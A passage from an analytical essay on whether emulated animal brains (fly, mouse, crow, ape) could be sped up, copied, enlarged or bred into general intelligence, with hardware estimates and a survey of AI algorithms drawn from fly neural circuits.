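All these models have fixed connections, which helps them fit on so few chips. Wang's group saved memory by letting inputs of equal strength to a neuron share one entry. This cut the largest number of entries any neuron needed from 10,356 to 165. In a fly that learned, those strengths would become unequal and the saving would shrink. A level 4 fly would probably need more hardware or run more slowly.

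#### From a human to a mouse

An emulation of a larger brain has to be spread over many chips, which must exchange spikes. One published estimate is that a human emulation that can learn would need about 20,000 chips comparable to the H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2023. Memory determines that number, because each chip holds only 80 gigabytes and the emulation has to store the state of some 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains.

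A mouse has about 230 billion synapses, roughly 1/740 of the human number, so it would need about 27 chips. Together these have 2.2 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the simple mouse model described earlier would need. The hardware for one human would run about 740 mice. Scaling by neurons instead gives 16 chips per mouse and about 1,230 mice. The human estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, which would change the number of chips per mouse but not the number of mice per human, because that depends only on the ratio of synapse or neuron counts.

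By the same estimate, one chip takes about 11 µs per step to update its 4.3 million neurons. Running at ten times real time would leave only 10 µs per step, so a human emulation could not run that fast, and about five times real time is a realistic limit. Each of the mouse's 27 chips would hold 2.6 million neurons and take about 6.6 µs per step, so the mouse emulation could run at most about 15 times real time, even if communication took no time.

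More chips would help, since each would have fewer neurons to update. Communication between chips would then limit the speed. At 100 times real time, a step lasts 1 µs, about as long as one round trip between chips, but the chips don't have to exchange spikes at every step. In the fly model, a spike takes 1.8 ms to arrive, so Wang's group could have one of their programs exchange spikes only once per simulated millisecond. At 100 times real time, this would leave 10 µs between exchanges. If signals in a mouse brain take as long to arrive, 100 times real time may be possible with enough chips.

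Physics does not make these limits permanent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, cites figures showing that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. The second premise is therefore sound, but for now it better supports running hundreds of emulated mice at a few times normal speed than running one at a million times normal speed.

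### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the main doubt about the third premise in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-level mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and thought that even this would be hard to confine. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

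At ten times real time, simulating a thousand years of dog experience would take a century. Finishing in one year would require computing a simulation step every 0.1 µs. The dog would also need a virtual world that ran just as fast, because a physical body would move too slowly for the sped-up brain.

Even with suitable hardware, there is little reason to expect that more running time would produce a human insight. A pet dog hears people talk for ten years or more and never learns to hold a conversation, whereas a child learns to in about three. Old dogs are not noticeably closer to conversation than young ones, as they should be if lack of time were the obstacle. More time didn't help the bumblebees either. The colony that had the two-step boxes for 24 days did no better than the colonies that had them for 12. Some bees with a demonstrator succeeded in far less time, because the demonstrator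 gave them information that extra time did not.

Vinge's explanation is that animals have to try each idea in the world, so they often invent things no faster than natural selection does, while people can first run through the possibilities in their heads. The rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze suggest this is a difference of degree, since they seem to have used a mental map. But mapping a maze takes much less imagination than designing machines that don't exist, and running an emulated rat faster would only let it use its map more often.

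An animal given a very long life might also reach the limits of its memory. Vinge thought that even a human mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A dog's mind would probably start repeating itself sooner, because it has less capacity.

#### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. According to the definition on the EA Forum, they must do so across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do things that people can't do in practice.

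Speeding up an emulated mouse would not produce a speed superintelligence, which means a human-level mind that runs faster. Running many mice is more promising, since the members of a collective can each be less intelligent than a person. But the collective has to divide its work into parts that its members can do. Ten thousand mice could search a large maze very quickly, but they could not translate a poem together, because a mouse cannot do any part of that job. Nobody would expect 1,230 mice to think like a human, although together they have about as many neurons as one.

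*Superintelligence 5* also compares working faster with adding more people. One person working ten times as fast finds a fact online ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. A group's main advantage is the variety of its members' knowledge and approaches. A thousand copies of the same mouse would start without this variety, though they would gain some as their experiences diverged.

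Bostrom argues that each of the three forms could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. But the first step is engineering, and a system that can't do engineering can't turn its speed into quality.

#### Mice as logic gates

Another reply comes from computer science. A person with enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time. A fast enough person could therefore run any program a computer can, including a smarter mind, so in principle speed can make up for quality. This doesn't work for a dog, because a dog can't follow a long list of written instructions.

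It might work for a large group of animals, though. An experimenter could probably train a mouse to press a lever unless two lights are both on. Engineers call this operation NAND, and they can build any digital circuit out of it. With enough mice, each watching lights that other mice control, engineers could in principle build a computer and run any program on it.

But the people who designed the circuit would have supplied all the generality. Each mouse would do the work of a few transistors, much less reliably, and would take 27 chips to emulate. Anyone who could write an intelligent program for this machine could run it directly on the chips. The example does show that evaluators need to find out both whether a group of emulated animals can solve a problem and how much of the solution came from the way people arranged the group.

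### Culture and selection among copies

Human abilities depend on accumulated knowledge as well as individual brainpower. Bridges and colleagues point out that nobody could work out how to split the atom from scratch in one lifetime. People learn what earlier generations discovered, add a little and pass it on, which researchers call cumulative culture. If animals have a weak form of cumulative culture, emulation might make it much stronger.

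Some animals build on what others have learned. When experimenters had pairs of homing pigeons make the same journey repeatedly and kept replacing one member, the pairs found efficient routes sooner than fixed pairs or single birds did, apparently because newcomers brought improvements. New Caledonian crows make several designs of leaf tool that seem to have a common origin. Japanese macaques began washing sweet potatoes in streams in the 1950s, and within a decade they were dipping them in seawater between bites. Bumblebees provide further evidence that an animal can acquire a behaviour it probably could not have invented.

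Animal culture is weakest at passing skills on. Only a third of the bees with a demonstrator learned to open the two-step box. If each skilled bee demonstrated to only one other bee, the skill's chance of surviving ten handovers would be (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. How the demonstrator opened the box also seemed to matter, because none of the five bees whose demonstrator made two separate pushes learned to open it.

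Software removes this problem. A laboratory could copy the one emulated bee that had learned the trick, and every copy would know it. Skills could then accumulate without loss, which doesn't happen in any living species. I think this is the best defence of the third premise.

Copying successful emulated mice could make finding the solution to a task much faster. Suppose a task has five steps and a mouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stumbling on each step per attempt. A mouse that has to get all five right in one attempt will need about 1,000^5, or a million billion, attempts on average. With 740 mice making one attempt a minute, this would take about 2.6 million years. If the laboratory instead replaces the other mice with copies of any mouse that gets one step right, each step takes about two minutes on average, and the whole task takes about ten.

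However, this works only if something recognises a correct step. In the bumblebee experiment, pushing the blue tab earned nothing, and the bees ignored it until the experimenters added a reward. The laboratory in the calculation must likewise recognise progress whenever it chooses which mouse to copy, and for an unsolved scientific problem nobody may know what progress looks like. Selection among copies could still produce animals that are very skilled at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as catching prey or balancing a robot, because those tasks can be scored automatically.

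Copying can't combine skills either. If one mouse has learned to open a lock and another has learned to find the key, the laboratory can copy either mouse but can't easily merge what they know. It would have to train a copy of one in the other's skill, and every new skill would have to fit into the same mouse-sized memory. Humans avoid this limit by keeping most of their collective knowledge outside any one brain, in other people and in writing. Animals without language can store very little that way. A laboratory could also select among brains that differ in their wiring, but that alters the brain and is a separate route to general intelligence.

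Animals that grow up in human homes have access to human culture but pick up very little of it, which suggests that they lack some of the abilities needed to use it. This counts against an argument that defenders of the third premise might make, that culture accounts for nearly all of the gap between humans and other animals and a perfect ratchet would therefore close it. Bostrom also disagrees that culture accounts for so much, citing the skills of isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who manage without a large civilisation. His evidence is not decisive, since hunter-gatherers also inherit a great deal of knowledge.

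### From fly to ape

For a fly, the third premise clearly fails. Flies learn simple associations, and a laboratory could run thousands of them, but neither speed nor numbers would give a fly anything resembling language or planning over many steps. Bees can do more, including the social learning that culture needs. But a colony already has many bees working in parallel, and three colonies still failed to open a box with two tabs.

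Emulated mice are also very unlikely to become generally intelligent. Selecting among copies might first become practically useful with mice, because mammals can learn flexible routes and habits. It would probably produce a set of mice that are expert at navigation or robot control. These might be useful, or harmful if misused, but people would still have to choose the goals and judge the results.

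Crows and monkeys are a less certain case. They use tools or keep up local traditions, and ravens have matched apes on several kinds of test. Nobody knows what a crow would do with centuries of practice and perfect inheritance of skills, since no living crow has had either. My guess is that it would become remarkably good at solving problems with physical objects but still be unable to learn from a book. I base this mainly on what crows do in ordinary lifetimes, so an evaluator should test an emulated crow that has been sped up or copied many times rather than rely on what zoologists know about live ones.

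It is quite uncertain whether an emulated ape could be generally intelligent. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a human, in a brain with much the same layout. Apes in language experiments have learned more than a hundred signs or symbols but shown little grammar, which suggests that extra time alone would not be enough. Still, researchers don't know exactly what separates an ape's mind from a human's, so they can't rule out that emulated apes could close the gap if they passed on skills perfectly. But apes are not small animals, and the technology to emulate one would be close to what a human emulation needs.

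## Whether an emulated animal brain could be enlarged or altered into a general intelligence

Besides running an emulated mouse brain faster or running a thousand copies of it, engineers could try to change the brain itself. A reader of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, commented that an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replied that someone else could take the emulation, multiply its cortex many times over and train the result with machine learning. If a mouse's cortex proved too limited, they could do the same with a monkey's or a chimpanzee's.

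The cortex is the layered sheet of cells on the outside of a mammal's brain, and people depend on it for language and planning. The argument for enlarging it has three premises:

1. The cortex runs much the same learning procedure in all its areas and in all mammals.
2. The human brain differs from smaller brains mainly in size.
3. Engineers can enlarge an emulated cortex and train it to use the extra capacity.

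If all three are true, an emulated mouse is an undersized general intelligence, and the rest is engineering.

### Is the cortex the same everywhere?

In 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, carries out the same basic operation. According to this hypothesis of cortical uniformity, one area handles vision and another hearing only because they receive different inputs.

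Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use, fit the hypothesis fairly well. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, mention an earlier estimate that the cortex might contain 1,000 cell types. The atlases instead found the most variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control functions such as hunger, breathing and swallowing. Different areas of cortex mostly have the same cell types in slightly different proportions. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution enlarges the cortex by making more copies of a standard circuit. But shared cell types are only indirect evidence that areas of cortex process information in the same way, since engineers can build very different circuits from the same components.

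#### The rewired ferrets

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur's group redirected signals from the eye to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the researchers operated on newborn ferrets, damaging one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cutting the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

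When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles and to particular directions of movement, as neurons in the visual cortex normally do. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* adds that the relay kept its normal arrangement of cells, so the new input did not change everything it reached.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes how the researchers also tested whether the ferrets could use this rewired cortex, by training them to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal route from the eye to the visual cortex. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of their ability to detect lights but still responded to sounds.

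Makin and Krakauer think that people read too much into this result. Detecting a light is a simple task, and nobody tested whether the ferrets could use their new sensitivity to angles. The early visual and auditory areas also have similar circuits to begin with. In both, input arrives in the fourth layer, neighbouring cells amplify it, and inhibitory cells keep it in check. It is an open question whether visual signals would have had the same effect in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

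Their review also covers strokes around the time of birth, when the brain should be most adaptable. Most children who have such a stroke have lifelong disabilities. Some recover normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, but they use the matching areas on the right, which already contribute somewhat to language in healthy people. If any patch of cortex could take on any function, recovery should be more common and the new location less predictable.

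These objections count against the strong claim that all cortex is interchangeable. They are compatible with a weaker one, since Makin and Krakauer themselves suggest that the early sensory areas perform a general operation on whatever input they get. But the good evidence is about those early areas, which is a problem for the enlargement argument. An enlarged mouse would need its extra cortex to take up language and abstract planning, and no rewiring experiment has tested anything like that.

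#### Differences between areas and species

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends uniformity while accepting that the cortex varies a good deal. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, notes that some areas have three layers and others six or more, and that one study distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. Byrnes compares these differences to different settings of a single learning program, which might learn faster in one place than in another. Three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, and if the two ran unrelated programs, it would be hard to see how the cortex in between could work.

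Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree. They hold that the cortex contains modules that evolved for particular jobs. If they are right, enlarging a mouse's cortex would make its existing modules larger but would not add one for language.

There is less evidence on whether the settings are the same across species. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras?* discusses experiments in which rat neurons thrived in mouse brains, so the two species must share many of the rules of brain development. But mice and rats are close relatives, and in the cortex samples mentioned earlier, macaque neurons received far fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. Even if Byrnes is right about the program, nobody knows whether the mouse's settings would work in a human-sized cortex.

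### Is the human brain a scaled-up version of a smaller one?

For primates, the second premise has good support. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used a new method of counting cells and concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the usual ratio of neurons in the cerebellum to neurons in the cortex. The human brain is unusual only in its total number of neurons.

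Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* reports that the human cortex has 16 billion neurons, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. The prefrontal region, which people use for complex planning, has the same share of the cortex's neurons in humans as in other primates. So going from a chimpanzee's cortex to a human's would mean multiplying the number of neurons by only about 2.5.

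Rodent brains follow a different rule. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification across rodent and primate brains* (2013) compares the volume V of the cortex with its number of neurons N:

V ∝ N^1.649 in rodents, and V ∝ N^0.971 in primates

The simulated mouse cortex that the Allen Institute helped to build has 9 million neurons, so a cortex with as many neurons as a human's would need about 1,800 times as many. The two rules give very different volumes:

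| Increase in neurons | Increase in volume, rodent rule | Increase in volume, primate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 45 times | 9.4 times |
| 1,800 times | about 230,000 times | about 1,400 times |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any real rodent. Volume itself is also irrelevant to a computer, but the rule still matters because rodent brains grow so quickly in volume partly by having larger neurons with longer branches, whereas primate neurons stay about the same size. If engineers made 1,800 copies of a mouse's cortex without changing its neurons, the result would follow neither rule, and they couldn't look to any animal for evidence of whether such a brain works.

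An emulation would avoid some of the limits on living brains. *Evolution of the human brain* argues that a biological brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours, and becomes less efficient beyond that. Programmers could shorten the delay between distant neurons in an emulation, although the chips running it would still take time to exchange signals.

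Even among primates, it's hard to tell how much of our intelligence comes from brain size. Chen and Macosko suggest that the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years because this mostly took more copies of existing circuits, not new types of cell. But our ancestors also acquired language and longer childhoods, and we can't test what the extra neurons would have done alone. Gorillas have perhaps 40% more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, but researchers haven't found them to be clearly more intelligent.

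### What enlargement would take

#### Wiring for the new neurons

The Allen Institute's simulated mouse cortex has 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 per neuron. If engineers added a copy of it as a second cortical sheet, the number of neurons would double, but possible connections would quadruple, from 81 trillion ordered pairs of neurons to 324 trillion. Half of those pairs would have one neuron in each sheet. Data from the original mouse can't show which of these pairs to connect, because it had only one sheet.

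| Method | Synapses per neuron | Total synapses | Synapses without an original to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the two sheets unconnected | 2,900 | 52 billion | 0 |
| Redirect a tenth of each neuron's synapses to the other sheet | 2,900 | 52 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Connect the same fraction of all pairs as before | 5,800 | 104 billion | 52 billion |

The first method requires no invention, but it produces two ordinary cortices side by side. With the second, engineers have to choose a partner for each of 5.2 billion synapses. Picking one neuron out of 9 million takes about 23 bits, so the whole list would fill about 15 gigabytes, not counting the strength of each synapse. The genome, at less than 1 gigabyte, is too small to hold such a list, so living brains must grow their wiring by general rules and then adjust it through experience. Engineers would need those rules, which a map of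 an adult brain doesn't contain.

They would also have to decide what the new sheet is for. If it receives the same signals from the whiskers and eyes as the first, it will probably learn the same things. If it receives only the first sheet's output, it might learn more abstract patterns or nothing useful.

Some brain regions would be easier to enlarge. The cerebellum, the hippocampus and the fly's centre for learning about smells all have a layer of small cells that seem to mix their inputs partly at random. Byrnes points out that genetically identical flies have different connections in this layer. Engineers could therefore enlarge such a layer by adding cells and connecting them at random. However, these layers may contribute little to general intelligence. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion such cells, more than half of the neurons in the brain, yet some people born without a cerebellum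 live independently and have jobs.

#### Learning, and something to learn from

New connections are useless until the brain learns how strong each should be. Byrnes divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", made up mainly of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a "steering subsystem", made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem is over 90% of the human brain by volume. Genes give it learning rules, a broad wiring plan and various settings, but at first its output is no more useful than chance. The steering subsystem works from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and directly triggers running away.

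Byrnes is confident in this division but accepts that it is hard to test. For decades, researchers have argued over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or stick out their tongues at any interesting sight or sound. Even when a newborn clearly does something useful, the baby may have learned it in the womb, or the brainstem may be responsible. Byrnes relies most on how well the theory explains other facts about the brain, which is weaker support than a direct experiment. The cell atlases also fit the theory, but Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their interpretation, so their agreement is not independent.

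If the theory is correct, an adult mouse's cortex contains mostly knowledge of that one mouse's life. Anyone trying to develop a general intelligence from it would want the brain's learning rules and its layout at birth, and would then have to raise the enlarged brain from infancy. At five times real time, roughly the practical limit for a human-sized emulation on current chips, ten years of childhood would take two years. The brain would also need a body and a rich virtual world, or some other source of experience. Text would be hard to use at first, because a mouse has no innate reason to attend to words.

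This is a problem for the enlargement argument, because a scan of a mouse's brain shows what the mouse has learned but not necessarily the rules by which it learned. Engineers would need those rules to train the larger cortex the way a brain learns, but if they had them, they could write the learning program directly and would hardly need the mouse, except to check their work. The uniformity hypothesis therefore suggests that a brain's learning rules are more valuable than any particular emulation.

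#### Drives suited to the task

A larger cortex would still need innate rewards to direct its learning. In *Two subsystems*, a later post in the same series, Byrnes argues that squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery but different innate rewards. In simplified terms, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human brainstem rewards gaining status. An emulated mouse with an enlarged cortex and its original drives might therefore become extremely good at finding food and avoiding owls without taking an interest in mathematics.

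Byrnes thinks that general intelligence probably requires a curiosity drive, at least early on. In machine learning, adding curiosity helped programs succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with few rewards. But curiosity alone could lead a mind to study the shapes of clouds forever. Human babies also seem to be innately drawn to faces and speech, and engineers might need to give an emulated mouse brain a similar tendency.

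Changing the drives would remove much of the reason to trust an emulated animal. One reader in the LessWrong discussion expected a superintelligence made from a chimpanzee to be safer than one made by scaling up today's AI models. That might be true if it kept a chimpanzee's social instincts and they still worked in a much more capable mind. But Byrnes argues that social instincts aren't necessary for intelligence, since some highly capable people seem to lack them. A developer who cared only about performance could leave them out.

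### Breeding and editing

Engineers who don't understand a brain well enough to redesign it could make random changes to many copies, keep the ones that do best on a test, and repeat. An older argument on LessWrong applies this to human uploads (emulations of particular people), which could run the process on copies of themselves to select for general intelligence. Most changes would do harm, creating many damaged minds. And because nobody knows which features of a brain support its values, the successful copies might gradually stop caring about what the original person cared about. With luck, they would become clever enough to improve themselves in a more controlled way before their values had drifted far. More time between generations would give them a better chance to work out how.

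Much of this doesn't carry over to animals. A human upload is already generally intelligent, so it can understand the goal, design the tests and eventually replace blind selection with engineering. An emulated mouse can't do any of these things, so people would have to direct every generation until the animals were most of the way to human intelligence. They would also need a test of general intelligence that works on mice, since selecting for success in mazes would probably only produce mice that are good at mazes.

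In a human upload, selection could damage values people would like to keep, but a mouse has no human values to lose. If selection eventually produced a very intelligent mouse, its goals would come from a mixture of mouse instincts and whatever the tests rewarded, and slowing the process would not make them more human. People might also be less reluctant to create thousands of damaged mice than thousands of damaged people, so they would have less reason to stop.

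Random changes to a finished brain are a poor starting point for breeding emulations. Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, imagines a perfect emulation that nobody understands and expects that changing random bits would mostly break it. The models of the fly's compass support this, since changing their connection strengths by only 1% could make their errors seven times as large. Evolution changes genes rather than adult wiring. Genes alter how a whole brain grows, so one mutation can produce more neurons that still connect sensibly. To breed emulations this way, engineers would need to simulate brain development, which they would also need to do to enlarge a cortex.

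Time is a further obstacle. A mouse takes about two months to mature. An emulated mouse running at 15 times real time would take four days, which allows some 90 generations a year. At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations separate us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. Breeding that many generations of emulated mice would take about 2,700 years. Deliberate selection can work much faster than natural selection, but it would also have to start from a mouse rather than an ape.

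Targeted editing is more promising than random change. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum thread, points out that engineers could make any emulated neuron fire at will, change the number of receptors on its surface and repeat an experiment billions of times. They could use these methods to change what an emulated animal finds pleasant or painful, or to find better values for a few broad settings, such as how quickly each region learns. Searching through a few settings is far easier than searching through billions of synapses. The thread concedes that adding sections to an existing brain has no precedent. These experiments would probably teach researchers a lot about how brains work, and that knowledge might be more useful for building AI than the edited animal.

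### What would make enlargement credible

Nobody can yet try this properly, because today's fixed-connection models have no way to use new neurons. Suppose someone doubled the number of synapses on every cell in the fly model described earlier. A cell that stayed silent when it received 100 inputs at once would now receive 200 and fire, and the whole brain might become wildly overactive. A living brain could weaken its synapses to compensate, but a fixed-connection model can't.

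Engineers could get around this by training the enlarged model with standard machine-learning methods. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the more developers rely on such training to fill gaps, the less the result resembles the original brain. As with the digital sphinx, the enlarged model's abilities might come mostly from the training, so its success would not show that a mouse's cortex can be scaled up.

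A convincing experiment would begin with an emulated newborn mouse that, using only its own learning rules, learns as fast as live mice and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Researchers would then double its cortex by growth rules fixed in advance, raise the enlarged emulation in the same virtual world, and test it on many tasks that ordinary mice can't learn. They would compare it with the normal emulation given the same extra computing time, and with an ordinary neural network of the same size trained on the same experience.

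If the enlarged mouse did better on most of the tasks, and a second and third doubling brought further gains, the enlargement argument would be worth taking seriously. But it would take about eleven doublings to get from a mouse's cortex to one the size of a human's, and the gains could stop at any of them. The same result in a chimpanzee would be much more alarming, because just over one doubling would give it as many cortical neurons as a person.

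## What AI systems have already taken from small brains

Engineers can borrow from an animal's brain without emulating or enlarging the whole of it. They might take a principle, meaning an idea about how a circuit works, and program it in their own way. They might use the wiring pattern in a connectome as the layout of an artificial network. Or they might run a copy of the circuit as a component. So far, principles have led to some useful algorithms, the evidence on wiring patterns is mixed, and running copies seem to have served only research and entertainment.

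### How a fly's sense of smell became an algorithm

The best-known principle borrowed from small brains concerns search. A computer searching billions of pictures for the ones most similar to a given picture can't compare that picture with all the others. Programmers therefore often use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each item a short tag, so that similar items tend to get similar tags. The computer then compares only the tags.

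Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, argued that fruit flies do the same with smells. A fly that has learned to avoid an odour should also avoid a slightly different version of it, so the two need similar tags in the fly's brain. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The fly has 50 types of smell receptor, and each odour activates them to different degrees. The circuit rescales the 50 signals so that their average is about the same for every odour, which stops the fly from confusing a strong smell with a different one.
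2. The signals spread out to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each one adds up the signals from about six receptor types, which the 2017 model picks at random.
3. A single inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. The 100 or so that keep firing are the odour's tag.

Here is a toy version with five receptor types and eight Kenyon cells, each of which adds two signals. After rescaling, odour A produces the signals (10, 2, 6, 1, 1), odour B produces (8, 1, 6, 2, 3) and odour C produces (1, 7, 1, 9, 2). The two most active cells, in bold, form the tag:

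| Kenyon cell | Receptor types it adds | Odour A | Odour B | Odour C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | **16** | **14** | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | **12** | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | **16** |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 5 | **11** |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | 11 | **11** | 3 |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

A and B are similar smells, and they share one of the two cells in their tags. C shares no cells with either. A fly that had learned to avoid whatever activates cells 1 and 2 would be somewhat wary of B and indifferent to C.

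The standard method multiplies every input by a random number and adds up the results. With five inputs, each sum takes ten operations, so three sums take 30. The fly's method needs only two additions per cell in this example, so 30 operations are enough for 15 cells. The most active cells are more informative when they are chosen from a larger set.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on collections of 10,000 images or words. On one set of images, with four active cells per tag and the same amount of arithmetic for each method, the fly's method scored 32.4% for finding the true nearest matches. Picking four cells at random, which works about as well as the standard method, scored 17.7%. With many more cells, closer to the proportions in a real fly, the fly's method scored 44.8% on handwritten digits, compared with 16.0% for the standard method.

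The comparison on digits was less equal than it looks, because the larger network did about 98 times as much arithmetic as its rival, according to Senge's *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (2026). When Senge let the standard method use the same amount of arithmetic to produce longer codes, the standard method found better matches on all four datasets tested. The fly's method performs well with very few active cells. That might suit chips on which each active unit uses energy, but Senge did not test any hardware.

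Other researchers have extended the algorithm. *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2018) notes that earlier hashing schemes had used several of the fly's tricks separately, but not in this combination. Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020), in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*, replaced the random connections with ones learned from data and beat previously published results. *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024) uses the method to search for whole sets of items. The fly circuit also signals when a smell is new. The Salk Institute's *fruit fly brains improve on a well-known computer algorithm* suggests using this to spot duplicates or oddities in patient databases and news feeds.

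None of this required a connectome. In 2017 nobody had a full map of the connections to an adult fly's Kenyon cells, so the model used random ones. Senge has since tested the model with the real connections from four flies and with shuffled versions that kept each cell's number of connections. The real connections did slightly worse, by a median of 1.6%.

Senge also found a way to improve on the fly's wiring for search. In one hemisphere, a typical receptor type reaches about 195 Kenyon cells, but one type reaches 473. Spreading the connections evenly improved retrieval by 4 to 6% on average in all seven hemispheres tested. The unevenness may help a fly, for example by giving more weight to the smell of food, but that isn't useful in a search engine.

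### The same circuit applied to words

*Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (Liang, Ryali and colleagues, 2021) used the circuit to represent the meanings of words. Its program slides a window of 11 words along a text of about six billion words. At each position, the words in the window activate 400 simulated Kenyon cells. The cell that responds most strongly adjusts its connections to match those words, with extra weight for rare ones. Cells gradually come to respond to groups of words that occur together. A word's tag is the 51 cells it activates most, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar tags.

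The researchers tested how well the tags matched people's judgements of which words are similar. The fly network scored below GloVe and word2vec, two standard methods of the time, on all six tests. On one test it nearly tied with GloVe (63.7 against 64.0), but on another it scored 21.0 against word2vec's 41.7. It did better against other methods that compress words into very short codes, beating them all on two of the six tests.

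The fly network's main advantage was that it trained in about a tenth of the computing time needed for BERT, a well-known language model from Google. It was less accurate at classifying text, but Liang and colleagues call the loss relatively small. They had the network learn its connections, even though real flies may use random ones, because they wanted a useful AI system and learned connections work better.

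### Fly wiring as a network design

Programmers can use a connectome as a design by keeping the list of which neurons connect to which, replacing the neurons with simple mathematical units and training some of the remaining parameters. Yu, Qin and colleagues did this in *Biological Processing Units* (2025) with the brain of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons. They left its connections fixed and trained only the layers that feed signals in and read them out. The system recognised 98% of handwritten digits and 58% of the small photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 test. A network of similar size with a fixed random middle layer recognised 97% and 52%.

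Both scores are low by modern standards, since ordinary image networks passed 95% on CIFAR-10 years ago. A chess version did better, solving 91.7% of a set of puzzles, but it used a conventional trained network to read the board and a conventional search that looked six moves ahead. Yu and colleagues did not test a version with shuffled wiring, so the results don't show whether the larva's particular connections helped.

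Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, did include that test. They started with the male fly's 25.6 million connections, discarded the synapse counts and the difference between excitation and inhibition, and trained the strength of every connection from scratch. One copy of the network learned to add pairs of numbers with totals up to 100. It was trained on 3,584 sums and tested on 792 new ones.

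A second copy learned to describe sensations on a fly's legs with a vocabulary of 100 words. Each test used two sequences of sensations, such as strong pressure on the middle leg followed by weak movement on the front leg, and the same two sensations in reverse order. The copy had to match each sequence with one of two sentences. It passed only if both correct pairings scored higher than both wrong ones, which would happen by chance one time in six.

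The table sets these results beside those of other studies that compared real wiring with shuffled wiring:

| Task | Measure | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 | correct answers | 92.8% | 67.9% | Cho and colleagues |
| Describing leg sensations | correct answers | 61.6% | 44.2% | Cho and colleagues |
| Walking straight in a simulated body | error in direction | 5.57° | 7.77° | Jin and colleagues |
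| Walking round a moderate bend | error in direction | 6.36° | 9.72° | Jin and colleagues |
| Detecting motion, after five training steps | average error | 0.516 | 0.517 | Dhiman |
| Similarity search | quality of matches | 1.6% worse (median) | baseline | Senge |

The gains in the first four rows are large. Cho and colleagues also compared the real wiring with 20 different shuffled networks on the language task. The real wiring scored 71.4%, and the best shuffled network scored 58.9%. Dhiman's result is weaker evidence in the other direction, because it came from very short training and light shuffling, whereas less than 1% of the original connections survived in Cho's shuffled networks.

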